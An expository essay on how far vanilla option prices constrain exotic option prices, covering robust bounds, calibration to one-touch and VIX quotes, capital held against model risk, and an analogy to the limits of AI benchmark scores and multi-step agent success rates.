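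This way of bounding exotic prices is older than the theorem. In 1998 David Hobson found bounds for lookback options using only the distribution of the share price on the final date. A one-touch option, which pays 1 if the share reaches a level B, shows how such a hedge works. The bank buys 1/(B − K) calls with a strike K below B. If the share reaches B, the bank shorts 1/(B − K) shares. The calls and the short position then pay at least (S − K)/(B − K) + (B − S)/(B − K) = 1, where S is the final price. If the share never reaches B, the bank owes nothing and the calls pay at least zero.

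In the three-step market, the best hedge for the one-touch at 110 is a tenth of the date-3 call with strike 100, which costs 0.375. The one-touch must also be worth at least 0.25, the probability that the share ends at 110 or higher. The tree's price of 0.354 and the coin-toss market's price of 0.3125 are both within these limits. A lookback that pays the share's highest price is like a collection of one-touches at every level, and a bank can cover it with one such hedge per level.

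### How wide the ranges are

Beiglböck and colleagues used vanilla prices from 2 February 2012 to calculate bounds for forward-start calls on the DAX. The strike depended on the index level one year later, and the option matured six months after that. For each of these two dates, they had vanilla prices at 18 strikes, ranging from 30% to 200% of the index. A local volatility model and a stochastic-local volatility model, both fitted to the vanillas, gave prices inside the bounds, as they should. The bounds were far apart, and the researchers concluded that vanilla smiles constrain forward-start options poorly.

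Badikov, Jacquier and colleagues (2016), in *No-Arbitrage Bounds for the Forward Smile Given Marginals*, found wide ranges even without a smile. They generated vanilla prices from Black-Scholes with a volatility of 20%, for the same two maturities. The exotic was a forward-start straddle, a call and a put together, which pays the distance between the final price and a strike set after one year. For a share that costs 100 today, hedges made from calls with 18 strikes gave these bounds:

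| Strike, relative to the price in one year | Lowest price | Black-Scholes price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.0 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| 100% | 3.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| 120% | 20.0 | 21.4 | 25.4 |

At a strike of 100%, the bounds correspond to implied volatilities of about 7% and 26%. The percentage range is much narrower at the other strikes because most of the price there is the difference between the share price and the strike, which is about 20 in any model.

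Vanilla prices do determine the mean square of the move between the two dates, which is the difference between the two variances, or 210 in this example. If the share always moves by the same distance, up or down, that distance is the square root of 210, or 14.5, and the straddle with a strike of 100% has the same price. No model with this mean square can give a higher price, so knowing the prices of calls at every strike would lower the 14.9 to 14.5 or less. The straddle's price can be far lower if the share usually doesn't move but occasionally moves a long way.

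Hobson and Klimmek (2015), in *Robust price bounds for the forward starting straddle*, found the model that gives the lowest price for a strike of 100%. For a given mean square, a move has a smaller average size if it is usually zero and occasionally large. A move that is always +1 or −1 has a mean square of 1 and an average size of 1. A move that is +10 or −10 with probability 1/200 each, and otherwise zero, has the same mean square but an average size of only 0.1. Their solution therefore leaves the share price unchanged with as much probability as the two marginal distributions allow, and otherwise moves it to one point far above or one far below. In the Black-Scholes example, this method gives a lowest implied volatility of 6.95%, almost the same as the 6.98% that Badikov and colleagues got from hedges.

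The bounds include models in which a share is likely to end a six-month period at exactly the price at which it began. No trader believes that, but vanilla prices can't exclude such models. Beiglböck and colleagues go further and call it "inappropriate" to fit stochastic volatility models to vanilla smiles to price exotics that depend strongly on future volatility. The bounds don't establish that, because we can infer little about the range of prices across plausible models from the range across all models. The disagreement between specific models that banks do use is a stronger reason to worry.

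Asian options, which pay according to the average price over several dates, have tighter bounds. In the two-date market, a call on the average of the two prices with a strike of 95 pays 10 if the price goes from 90 to 120 or from 110 to 100, and 20 if it goes from 110 to 120. Its price is 7.5 + 10x, which is between 7.50 and 8.00. With a strike of 100, the call is worth 5.25 in every model, because raising x spreads out the prices that follow 90 and narrows the spread of those that follow 110, and the two effects cancel for this payoff.

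One way to get narrower ranges is to allow fewer models. Gierjatowicz, Sabate-Vidales and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pricing and Hedging via Neural SDEs*, argue that bounds over all calibrated models may be too wide to use. They consider only models in which the price moves continuously and neural networks supply the volatility functions. They train the networks to match the vanillas while pushing the exotic's price as low or as high as possible. In their test, Heston's model supplied the vanilla prices, for six maturities up to a year. The exotic was a one-year lookback that pays the difference between the highest price and the final price. Its true value was 17.4 for a share that starts at 100. When they allowed only local volatility models, they found these prices:

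| Vanilla strikes per maturity | Lowest | Fitted to vanillas only | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13.6 | 17.5–17.8 | 22.4 |
| 21 | 15.3 | 18.0–18.2 | 20.8 |
| 31 | 16.5 | 18.3–18.4 | 19.8 |
| 41 | 16.9 | 18.3–18.4 | 19.3 |

The true ranges may be wider, because the training doesn't always find the extremes. With 11 strikes, the four attempts to find the highest price gave prices from 18.4 to 22.4.

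More strikes narrow the range, as Dupire's theorem would suggest, but towards the wrong value. Gierjatowicz and colleagues conjecture that with unlimited strikes and maturities they would recover the unique local volatility surface. The lookback's price in that model appears to be about 18.4, 6% above its true value. If so, a range calculated from enough quotes would exclude the true price, because that price comes from Heston's model, which isn't a local volatility model. When they let volatility move randomly on its own, they again found noticeable ranges.

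### Airoldi's argument that fitted models agree

Some practitioners think the wide bounds matter little. Airoldi (2025), writing at Mediobanca, argues in *A High-Level Framework for Practically Model-Independent Pricing* that models calibrated to the same vanilla surface tend to give similar exotic prices in practice, and offers an explanation.

The method starts with paths simulated from any model the bank already has. Each path gets a weight, and the weights must make the average payoffs of vanilla and binary options equal their market prices. A computer then searches for the weights that give the exotic its lowest and highest prices. Airoldi tried this with paths from three models: Heston's, Merton's jump-diffusion and Black-Scholes. The exotic was a reverse cliquet, which pays

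max(0, H + average of min(Rᵢ, 0)),

where H is a fixed amount and Rᵢ is the return in period i. The holder starts with H and loses the average of the negative returns, with positive returns counting as zero.

Airoldi ran three versions of the search. The first imposed only the vanilla and binary prices. The second also penalised the dispersion of forward volatilities, which are the implied volatilities of forward-start options. The third added a penalty on the dispersion of the weights, which favours nearly equal weights.

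| Version | Range from one model's paths | Gap between Heston and Merton midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla and binary prices only | Shrinks as dates are added, then levels off above zero | About as large as the range |
| With forward-volatility penalty | Narrower | A few cents per 100 invested |
| With both penalties | Almost zero | Small but visible |

Only the first version measures what vanilla prices guarantee, and it leaves a gap. Airoldi attributes this gap to the slope of future smiles, which vanilla prices don't determine. The other versions nearly agree because of their penalties, which contain no market information. The penalties favour one kind of model, much like the preference for smooth local volatility surfaces. If the market's forward volatilities varied a lot, the penalties would make the price less accurate.

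The two-date market shows what a penalty on weights does. Suppose a simulation produces all six paths equally often. Making the weights as equal as possible then means minimising the sum of the squared path probabilities, which gives x = 0.025 and a price of 0.50 for the knock-out call. With the penalty, the bank gets a single price instead of a range from 0 to 1, although it has learned nothing new about the market.

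That number also depends on the simulation. Suppose another simulation produces the path from 110 to 80 a tenth as often as each of the other paths. Putting probability on that path now requires unusually large weights, so the penalty favours a higher x. The same calculation gives x = 0.036 and a price of 0.71. Airoldi presents a theorem that the result doesn't depend on the simulation if both sets of paths can replicate the same payoffs. Both sets here contain the same six paths, so they meet that condition, but they give different prices when the weight penalty is used alone.

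Airoldi also writes that if the simulated paths already match the whole vanilla surface, equal weights are the only solution. This can't be right in general. Paths simulated from the model with x = 0.025 match every vanilla in the two-date market, but a bank can still reweight them to get any price from 0 to 1.

Even in the version without penalties, we should expect narrow ranges for reasons that have little to do with vanillas. Airoldi chose Heston's parameters to match the variance of Merton's model and its skewness and kurtosis at short maturities, so those two models were similar from the start. Also, the reverse cliquet is worth roughly H minus the average loss, which is about 2.3% with a volatility of 20% and monthly returns. Models can disagree only about the loss, so when H is large, their disagreement is a small percentage of the whole price.

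The number of paths may matter too. Airoldi lists 2,048 paths in the settings, and the largest test, with 100 dates, imposed between 1,000 and 2,000 pricing constraints. If that test also used 2,048 paths, the constraints would leave the weights little room to vary, whatever the market was like. On the other hand, Airoldi's constraints omit the martingale condition from each date to the next, which can make the ranges too wide. For both reasons, the ranges aren't the robust bounds that Beiglböck and colleagues define.

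The method works with a bank's existing software, and the 100-date test took less than two hours on an ordinary computer. But the evidence for agreement comes from simulated markets and one type of exotic option. In the Danish bank's data, the Heston and Merton models fitted vanillas about equally well but gave widely different prices for barrier options.

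## How do banks deal with what vanilla prices leave open?

Vanilla prices are consistent with a range of prices for most exotics, but a bank has to quote its client a single price. Banks look for more information in the prices of simple exotics and of contracts on volatility. They also hold capital in case the price they settle on is wrong.

### Fitting one-touch prices as well

Currency dealers quote indicative prices for one-touches. Bossens and colleagues report that touch and simple barrier options make up most of the trade in currency exotics. A bank can calibrate to these quotes only if its model has some freedom left after it has matched the vanillas, and a local volatility model has none. Many banks therefore use the stochastic-local volatility models described earlier, also called local-stochastic volatility models, in which the price moves by

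dS = L(S, t) √V S dW.

Here V is a variance that moves at random and L is the leverage function. By Gyöngy's theorem, the model fits every vanilla if L²(K, T) equals Dupire's local variance divided by E[V_T | S_T = K]. A mixing weight sets how random V is. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a stochastic volatility model, such as Heston's, to the vanillas as closely as possible.
2. Multiply its volatility of volatility by a weight between 0 and 1.
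3. Calculate the leverage function that makes the model match the vanillas exactly.
4. Price the quoted one-touches. If the prices are wrong, change the weight and return to step 2.

Suppose Dupire's formula gives a local volatility of 20% at some price and date, and the stochastic model gives volatilities of 10% and 30% there with equal probability. The average variance is 0.05, but Dupire's 20% requires 0.04, so the leverage function L has L² = 0.8 and the two volatilities become 8.9% and 26.8%. If a lower weight narrows the original pair to 15% and 25%, the leverage function turns them into 14.6% and 24.3%. The average variance is 0.04 in both cases, so the vanilla prices are the same, but volatility varies less in the second. With a weight of zero, it doesn't vary at all at a given price and date, and the model is a local volatility model.

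In *Mustache to Touch*, Wystup compares model prices for nine-month one-touches, using dollar-yen quotes from 23 January 2018, when a dollar cost 110.31 yen. A local volatility model and a mixed model with a weight of 75% both fitted the vanillas exactly but gave different one-touch prices. For touch levels below the current rate, the mixed model's price lay between the local volatility price and the fully stochastic model's price. Wystup adds that local volatility models tend to overprice touch contracts, as the tree did in the coin-toss market. Dealers' buying and selling prices for one-touches in the main currencies differ by only about 2% of the payout. That is $20,000 on a contract that pays $1 million, and a dealer whose model is off by more than that is likely to trade at a loss.

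Wystup says that in practice the weight is often fairly stable but depends on the currency pair. Bossens and colleagues likewise warn that a model that suits one pair may be wrong for another. They used two very different smiles in their tests, a shallow one for the dollar against the Swiss franc and a steep one for the dollar against the yen. A weight that stays stable from month to month is some evidence that the mixture captures how a currency behaves. But a bank can't use a weight fitted to one pair for another that has no one-touch quotes.

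Bossens and colleagues calibrate a cruder method, vanna-volga, to one-touches in a similar way. The method starts from the exotic's Black-Scholes price and finds a portfolio of three vanilla positions that matches the exotic's sensitivity to volatility, and how that sensitivity changes when the exchange rate or volatility moves. It then adds the difference between the portfolio's market cost and its Black-Scholes value. A barrier option may end early, after which the hedge is no longer needed, so they shrink this correction according to the probability of survival or the expected time until the rate hits the barrier. By tuning the shrinkage to one-touch quotes, they brought their prices close to those of large dealers for a wide range of exotics. However, the method isn't a consistent model, and they have to add separate checks to prevent arbitrage.

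Calibrating to exotics can also hide mistakes in the vanilla data. Brokers describe the curvature of a smile with a number called the butterfly, which has two definitions. Bossens and colleagues give values of 1.04% and 1.10% for the dollar against the franc, where a mix-up does little harm, but 0.20% and 1.45% for the dollar against the yen. A bank that confused the two yen values would set the implied volatilities on both sides of the smile about 1.25 percentage points too low. It could still find a mixing weight that reproduced a one-touch quote, but the weight would partly compensate for the error.

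In the three-step market, a model can fit the quotes and still leave other prices open. The one-touch at 110 costs 17/48 in the tree and 15/48 in the coin-toss market. Suppose dealers quote 16/48, or 0.333. A bank can match that quote and still fit every vanilla by giving each of the two models a probability of one half. The mixture also gives a price of 0.333 for a one-touch at 90, but that price depends on both models treating rises and falls alike, an assumption the quotes don't support.

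Let a be the probability that the share moves on date 3 after going to 110 and back to 100, and let c be the same probability after going to 90 and back. Vanilla prices determine only the average probability of a move over all routes to 100. As long as no move is larger than 10, a and c can each be anything from 0 to 1, because the probability for a share that has stayed at 100 can adjust to keep the average the same. The one-touch at 110 costs 3/8 − a/16. It gets cheaper as a rises, because more of the moves then come from shares that have already touched 110. By symmetry, the one-touch at 90 costs 3/8 − c/16. The bank can work out from the dealers' quote that a is 2/3, but the quote doesn't restrict c, so the one-touch at 90 can still cost anything from 0.3125 to 0.375.

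A currency dealer usually sees quotes on both sides of the current rate. If a single weight can't match both, the bank at least learns that its mixture is wrong.

### Adding contracts on volatility

Stock index traders have few quotes for exotic options but a large market in contracts on volatility, such as variance swaps. Vanilla prices already determine a variance swap's price in every model with continuous paths, so a quote for the swap adds information only about jumps.

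Contracts on the VIX say more about how volatility itself will move. The VIX is an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 options over the next 30 days, and traders can buy futures and options on its level at a later date. With zero interest, its square on that date is

VIX² = −(2/τ) E[ln(S₂/S₁)],

where S₁ is the S&P 500 on that date, S₂ is its level 30 days later, τ is 30 days in years, and the expectation uses what the market knows on that date. Today's vanilla prices determine the average of VIX², because they determine the value of a log contract for each maturity. They don't determine how widely the VIX will vary around its average.

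Suppose the VIX will be either 10 or 30, with equal probability. The average of its square, which can be worked out from vanilla prices, is 500, and the square root of that is 22.4. A VIX future, which pays the level of the index, should cost 20. If the VIX were certain to be 22.4, the vanilla prices could be the same, but the future would cost 22.4. So the gap between the future's price and the 22.4 implied by vanillas measures the uncertainty about future volatility. That uncertainty accounted for more than half of the Napoleon's expected coupon in the earlier example. VIX options give the whole distribution. But each contract covers only a 30-day window, and VIX futures extend less than a year ahead, whereas the Mediobanca note ran for three years.

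A bank that wants to use both markets needs one model that fits S&P 500 options, VIX futures and VIX options together. Finding one was an open problem for over a decade. Short-dated S&P 500 smiles are very steep, and a continuous model can usually produce them only if volatility is itself extremely volatile. VIX option prices implied that volatility was less volatile than that. Models fitted to the S&P 500 therefore overpriced VIX options, and models fitted to the VIX produced S&P 500 smiles that were too flat.

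The mathematician Julien Guyon published a solution in 2020. Guyon dropped continuous time and looked for a joint distribution of S₁, S₂ and the VIX on the first date. Each must have the marginal distribution implied by its own options. Given S₁ and the VIX, the average of S₂ must equal S₁ (the martingale condition), and the average of −(2/τ) ln(S₂/S₁) must equal the square of the VIX. Many joint distributions satisfy these conditions, so Guyon took the one closest to a chosen starting model, as measured by relative entropy. Guyon calculated it by adjusting the distribution to meet one condition after another until all of them held.

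Continuous models can now also fit S&P 500 and VIX options together. Gatheral and two co-authors fitted both markets closely with a model in which volatility depends on past price movements. In 2023 Guyon and Scander Mustapha did it with neural networks supplying the drift and volatility functions. The joint calibration problem now has several different solutions. This brings back the original difficulty, because models that agree on these options can still disagree on a contract that depends on something else, such as the order in which quiet and turbulent months arrive.

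More quotes of a kind the bank already has may not help. Cox and Grass (2023), in *Robust Option Pricing with Volatility Term Structure*, studied calls on variance, which pay the amount by which the total variance up to maturity exceeds a strike. They compared the model-free range of prices based only on quotes for vanillas that mature with the variance call to the range that also uses quotes for earlier maturities. They expected the extra quotes to narrow the range, but the effect was negligible in the market data they tested.

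Their method treats any continuous price path as a standard random path run on a clock that speeds up and slows down. The total variance is the clock's reading at maturity. The problem is then to choose when to stop the clock so that the stopped price has the distribution implied by vanillas. Stopping the path at each price level only after a certain time gives the lowest price for a variance call. Stopping it there only before a certain time gives the highest price, with some paths stopping early and others running for very long.

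A market with no smile helps explain why earlier maturities might add nothing. If every implied volatility is 20%, the variance call is cheapest in the Black-Scholes model, because variance there is certain. That model also fits all the earlier maturities, so quotes for them can't raise the lower limit. Cox and Grass found much the same at both limits with real smiles. But they first smoothed the noisy quotes by fitting well-known models to them, which may have removed irregularities between maturities that would have narrowed the range.

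One might guess that a new quote helps only with exotics that look like the quoted contract. In the three-step market, we can check this by adding the quote of 0.333 for the one-touch at 110 or, instead, a quote of 0.667 for the call on the number of moves:

| Contract | Vanillas only | With one-touch at 110 | With call on moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-touch at 110 | 0.313–0.375 | 0.333 | 0.313–0.354 |
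| Up-and-out call, strike 90, barrier 110 | 3.75–5.00 | 4.58 | 4.17–5.00 |
| One-touch at 90 | 0.313–0.375 | 0.313–0.375 | 0.313–0.354 |
| Call on number of moves, strike 1.5 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.667 |

The guess is only half right, because a quote helps with any contract whose price depends on the same unknown probabilities, whether or not the contracts look alike. The one-touch at 110 and the up-and-out call with the same barrier depend only on a, so the quote for the first determines the price of the second. The one-touch at 90 is the mirror image of the one at 110, but it depends only on c, so the quote does not narrow its price range. The quote does halve the range for the call on the number of moves, which looks nothing like a one-touch but depends on a + c. With quotes for both one-touches, the bank knows a and c and can price every contract in the example. A real market has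 far more than two unknowns, and nobody can list them so neatly.

### Holding capital against disagreement

Whatever quotes a bank uses, some disagreement between models will remain. In 2006 Cont proposed measuring it in money. The bank chooses a set of models that all reproduce the benchmark option prices to within the gap between buying and selling prices. It then values the exotic in each one and takes the difference between the highest and lowest values:

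μ(X) = max E_Q[X] − min E_Q[X],

where X is the exotic's payoff and Q runs over the models in the set. For a quoted vanilla, μ can't exceed the gap between its buying and selling prices. If the set contains only the tree and the coin-toss market, μ is 2/48, or 0.042, for the one-touch at 110.

The measure works best on a whole portfolio. The two models that Hirsa and colleagues compared gave prices 9.75 index points apart for a nine-month up-and-out call and the same distance apart for the matching knock-in call, so μ is 9.75 for each. Holding both is equivalent to holding a vanilla call, so μ for the pair is essentially zero, whereas adding the two separate values would give 19.5.

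Many models, including Heston's, don't fit vanilla prices exactly. Cont's second version of the measure includes these models but penalises their calibration errors. The bank subtracts each model's error from its price before finding the highest value, and adds the error before finding the lowest. A model that fits badly therefore affects the result only if its price is extreme.

Both versions depend on which models the bank includes. Adding a model cannot reduce μ, and if the set includes every possible model, μ equals the width of the robust bounds. A bank that compares two similar models will get a small μ and may still be badly wrong. Traders also have a reason to prefer a short list of models, since a larger μ makes their positions look riskier.

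European Union law requires a calculation of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016), a bank must work out a prudent value for its positions as well as the fair value in its accounts, and deduct the difference from its core capital. Where it can, the bank accounts for model risk by valuing the product with a range of plausible alternative models and calibrations. It then picks the price in that range at which it is 90% confident it could exit the position or do better.

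Suppose a bank's accounts show an exotic at €10 million, and the bank is 90% confident that it could sell it for at least €9.2 million. Under the simpler of two permitted formulas, the bank deducts half the €0.8 million gap, or €0.4 million. The other formula also uses the average of the possible values. If that is €9.8 million, the deduction is 10 − 0.5 × 9.8 − 0.5 × 9.2 = €0.5 million. The bank then adds up the deductions for all its models. The 50% discount is applied because the models are unlikely all to be wrong in the costly direction at once. The European Commission raised it to 66% during 2020 and returned it to 50% from 2021. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which prepares these standards, lists the 2020 amendment as in force in its *Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation*.

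The 90% figure is less exact than it sounds, because five models give five prices but no probabilities, and somebody has to judge how much weight each model deserves. The rule also considers only models that market participants use, and is concerned with the price the bank could get from those participants. If every dealer used the same wrong model, the range of prices would be narrow and the bank could sell at the common price, but it could still lose money if it kept the exotic and hedged it with that model.

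A bank that can't produce a range may use expert judgement instead. It must consider, among other things, how complex the product is, how many mathematical approaches are possible and whether the product has risks that nobody can hedge. The European Commission also lists "natural bounds" on an instrument's value as information to consider where relevant, which leaves room for robust bounds. The bank must tell its supervisor which models it treats this way, and check the method every year against a sample of models for which it does have a range. *Illiquid assets pricing still needs expert judgement, say banks* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June that EU regulators wanted more transparency in valuations, while banks said they still needed judgement for some assets.

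Some deductions don't depend on how far models disagree. If a bank can't apply the normal methods to a derivative, it deducts the whole unrealised profit plus 10% of the notional, the amount on which the contract's payments are based. For a contract with a notional of €50 million and an unrealised profit of €1 million, the deduction is €6 million. Banks with less than €15 billion of assets and liabilities at fair value can deduct 0.1% of the total, and the rate is the same for government bonds and exotic options.

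American supervisors set no such figure. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends that independent experts challenge a bank's models, and that banks compare model outputs with real outcomes and do further analysis before using a model for a new purpose. It contains no required reserve or confidence level, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and simpler forms of AI, but the Federal Reserve excluded generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

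## Does the same reasoning apply to AI benchmarks?

The Federal Reserve left generative AI out of its guidance on models, but part of the argument about options applies exactly to some tasks done by AI agents, which are models that act by themselves over many steps. These are tasks that an agent completes only if every step succeeds.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Without that assumption, the probability can be anything from 0 to 90%.

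To see why, imagine 100 such tasks, with ten failures at each step. If the same ten tasks fail at every step, the other 90 succeed. If a different ten fail at each step, all 100 fail.

The general limits follow from two facts. A chain can't succeed more often than its weakest step, and the probability that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. For m steps with success rates p₁, …, pₘ, this gives

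max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all steps succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

Mathematicians have known these limits, the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, since the mid-20th century. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply them to AI agents and point out that, for m steps, the lower limit is zero whenever the average step rate is at most 1 − 1/m. For ten steps that threshold is 90%. Above it, the lower limit is greater than zero. Ten steps at 95% give a range of 50% to 95%, and ten steps at 99% give 90% to 99%.

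The success rate on each step is like the price of a vanilla option, because it describes one step taken alone. These rates are marginal probabilities, but success on the whole chain depends on the joint distribution of outcomes across the steps, just as the price of an exotic option depends on a joint distribution.

Measuring how often pairs of steps succeed together helps, but it doesn't determine how often all the steps succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three steps that each succeed 60% of the time, where any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. A standard statistical model fitted to those figures gives a probability of 39.2% that all three succeed, but another joint distribution with the same figures gives 33.0%, the lowest possible value. The first step succeeds together with the second in 46.5% of cases and with the third in 46.5%. Both groups fall within the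 60% of cases in which the first step succeeds, so they must overlap in at least 33% of cases.

If failures fall on the same tasks, the independence calculation overestimates the failure rate of a chain and underestimates that of a system with a backup. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one model work in sequence, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If each copy failed on 10% of tasks, that overlap would make both fail on about 9.5%, rather than the 1% expected under independence, so the second copy would be almost useless as a check on the first.

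*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the independence calculation with results for chains of up to 20 requests to simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have passed 35% of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Wan and colleagues also think that if a model copes with the early steps in one simulated world, it tends to cope with the later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, accordingly treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments haven't confirmed as a law.

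AI benchmarks have a further problem that options don't. Calls with different maturities all describe the same share, but researchers often measure the success rates of steps in separate tests, and a step may go differently inside a chain. The bounds hold only for the rates within the chain. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time there, both should succeed at least 80% of the time. But if the first step's output confuses the agent and lowers the second step's rate to 50%, the chain succeeds at most half the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which deliberately inserting wrong earlier outputs made later answers less accurate. Agents can also notice and correct mistakes, which has the opposite effect.

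### What a score establishes

Suppose researchers draw 100 questions at random from a large population of questions, and a model answers 80 correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the model's success rate over the whole population is roughly between 72% and 88%.

In another paper titled *Position* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested this formula on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 71% to 87% here. Questions that come in groups are a bigger problem. If the 100 questions cover 20 passages, with five on each, and the model gets either all five right or all five wrong, the sample size is effectively 20. With that sample size, the first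 formula gives 62% to 98%.

*New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on that population.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that are together sufficient for generalising from a sample of test questions to a population: the questions are independent of the model, which rules out using them in training; they are independent draws from one population; and there are enough of them. Benchmark designers often write or collect questions instead of sampling them, so it may not be clear what the population is.

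Even when all three conditions hold, the score gives no information about the success rate on a different population without a further assumption. If the 100 questions came from a population of arithmetic problems, the model's success rate on contract law could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Ignoring sampling error, if half the questions in a new population come from the old one, the overall rate must be between 40% (if the model fails all the unfamiliar questions) and 90% (if it passes them all).

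Two models with the same score may also succeed on different questions. If each gets 80 out of 100 right, they may both be right on as few as 60, because their 20 wrong answers may fall on different questions. This is the chain bound again, with two models in place of two steps. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that such disagreement is common even among high-scoring models. An average score therefore leaves out which questions a model got right, and performance on a new task may depend on that detail.

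### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) made the term "underspecification" widely known. It called a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can return many different models that do equally well on data held back from training.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an early formal definition of underspecification. In one of its examples, a classifier learns to label photographs in which the cars are in cities and the birds are in the countryside. It can do this by recognising either the object or the background. Both methods label these photographs correctly, but a classifier that relies on the background would mislabel a bird in a street.

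For classifiers with two possible answers, they start from a class H of models and take the largest subset H′ in which

- every model has an error below a small limit on the training data,
- every model has an error below a small limit on the validation data, which come from the same source but are held back from training, and
- any two different models give different answers on almost every example from a new distribution.

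The degree of underspecification is the volume of H′ divided by the volume of H, where volume measures how much of the space of possible parameter values a set of models takes up.

Taken literally, the last condition is too strict. With only two possible answers, at least two of any three models must give the same answer on each example, so three models can't all differ from one another on almost every example. Requiring each pair of models to differ on a substantial share of examples would avoid the problem.

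Cont's measure of model risk suggests a definition that suits benchmarks better. Let s(f) be the scores of model f on a test battery, s* the observed scores and T(f) the model's score on a new test. Then

μ(T) = max T(f) − min T(f),

where f runs over all models in a chosen class whose scores s(f) are within a small margin of s*. If the class contains every conceivable model and the new test shares no questions with the battery, μ is 100 percentage points. Any smaller value has to come from a restriction on the class.

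Santos-Grueiro (2026) later reached the same conclusion by analysing the tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* proves that, under stated assumptions, a finite set of behavioural tests can identify only a group of models that behave alike on those tests. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) recommends checking which behaviours the tests can tell apart before running any model. It considers seven ways a model might respond to variations of a question. The original questions couldn't tell any of these apart, however many times they were run, but the full set of variations separated all seven.

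Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, prove a uniqueness theorem that resembles Dupire's. They ask a model for the speed of a falling droplet in a video that includes a ruler. The correct answer is proportional to three inputs: the number of pixels the droplet moves (m), the millimetres per pixel according to the ruler (c), and the stated number of frames per second (r). Their theorem covers models whose answers have the form

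answer = k × mᵃ × cᵇ × rᵈ.

An exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input, and a correct model has all three exponents equal to 1. The evaluator changes the inputs and sees how the answer changes. Doubling the picture's size doubles m and halves c, so a correct answer stays the same.

| What the model uses | Ruler's stated scale doubled | Picture enlarged | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
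| All three inputs | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| All but the ruler | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| All but the frame rate | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Nothing (fixed answer) | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

Changing only the ruler can't distinguish a model that ignores just the ruler from one that always gives the same answer, because neither model's answer changes. Quadrupling the scale doesn't help, for the same reason. In general, testing n inputs takes at least n changes, none of which is a combination of the others.

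As with Dupire's theorem, the result holds only for models in one class. Khanbayov and colleagues ran all three changes on one real model, and it fell outside the class. Its answers to two sizes of ruler change implied exponents with opposite signs. Testing a second size of the same change can therefore at least show that the theorem doesn't apply. A bank that has only vanilla prices can't run a similar check on whether volatility depends only on price and date.

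### What could restrict the class of AI models

Dupire got a unique answer by assuming, among other things, that the price path is continuous and that volatility depends only on the price and the date. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), school examinations rely on a similar restriction, which is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions can expose the mistake.

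"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have understood the concept. Let F_h be the set of ways people interpret the concept, and f* the correct one. Any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on every keystone question must be f*. An AI model may have an interpretation outside F_h that passes the keystone questions and fails elsewhere. In the paper's example, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

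Mancoridis and colleagues say that keystones are valid for AI models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. It would be enough for every interpretation a model could have to be one that a person could have. But nobody has listed the ways AI models can misunderstand things, and these may change with each new training method.

The similarities among AI models are the best candidate for a restriction. Most large language models have similar architectures, learn from overlapping collections of text and undergo similar further training. That process could produce only a small fraction of the conceivable models that score 80% on a benchmark, so it is reasonable to expect models with similar scores to be more alike than the bounds require.

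It doesn't make them unique, though. Teney and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained in the same way from different random starting points did equally well on familiar data but varied widely on new kinds of data. Those models were much smaller than today's, but they had more in common than two companies' products do. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two different models failed together less often than two copies of one model. They detected no further difference when the second model came from another company. This fits the idea that companies train models in broadly similar ways, but failing to detect a difference is weak evidence.

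Training also favours some solutions over others, much as Diaz-Lozano and Kloster's fitting method favoured simple price processes. That may explain why a flexible AI model often does well on new questions. But this tendency can only make some outcomes more likely, whereas Dupire's assumptions exclude the alternatives.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Vanilla option prices are much more precise than benchmark scores. A dealer's buying and selling prices put the value of an actively traded option within a narrow range, while a score from 100 questions is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. With 10,000 independent questions, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.8 points, but the score would still measure performance only on the population those questions came from.

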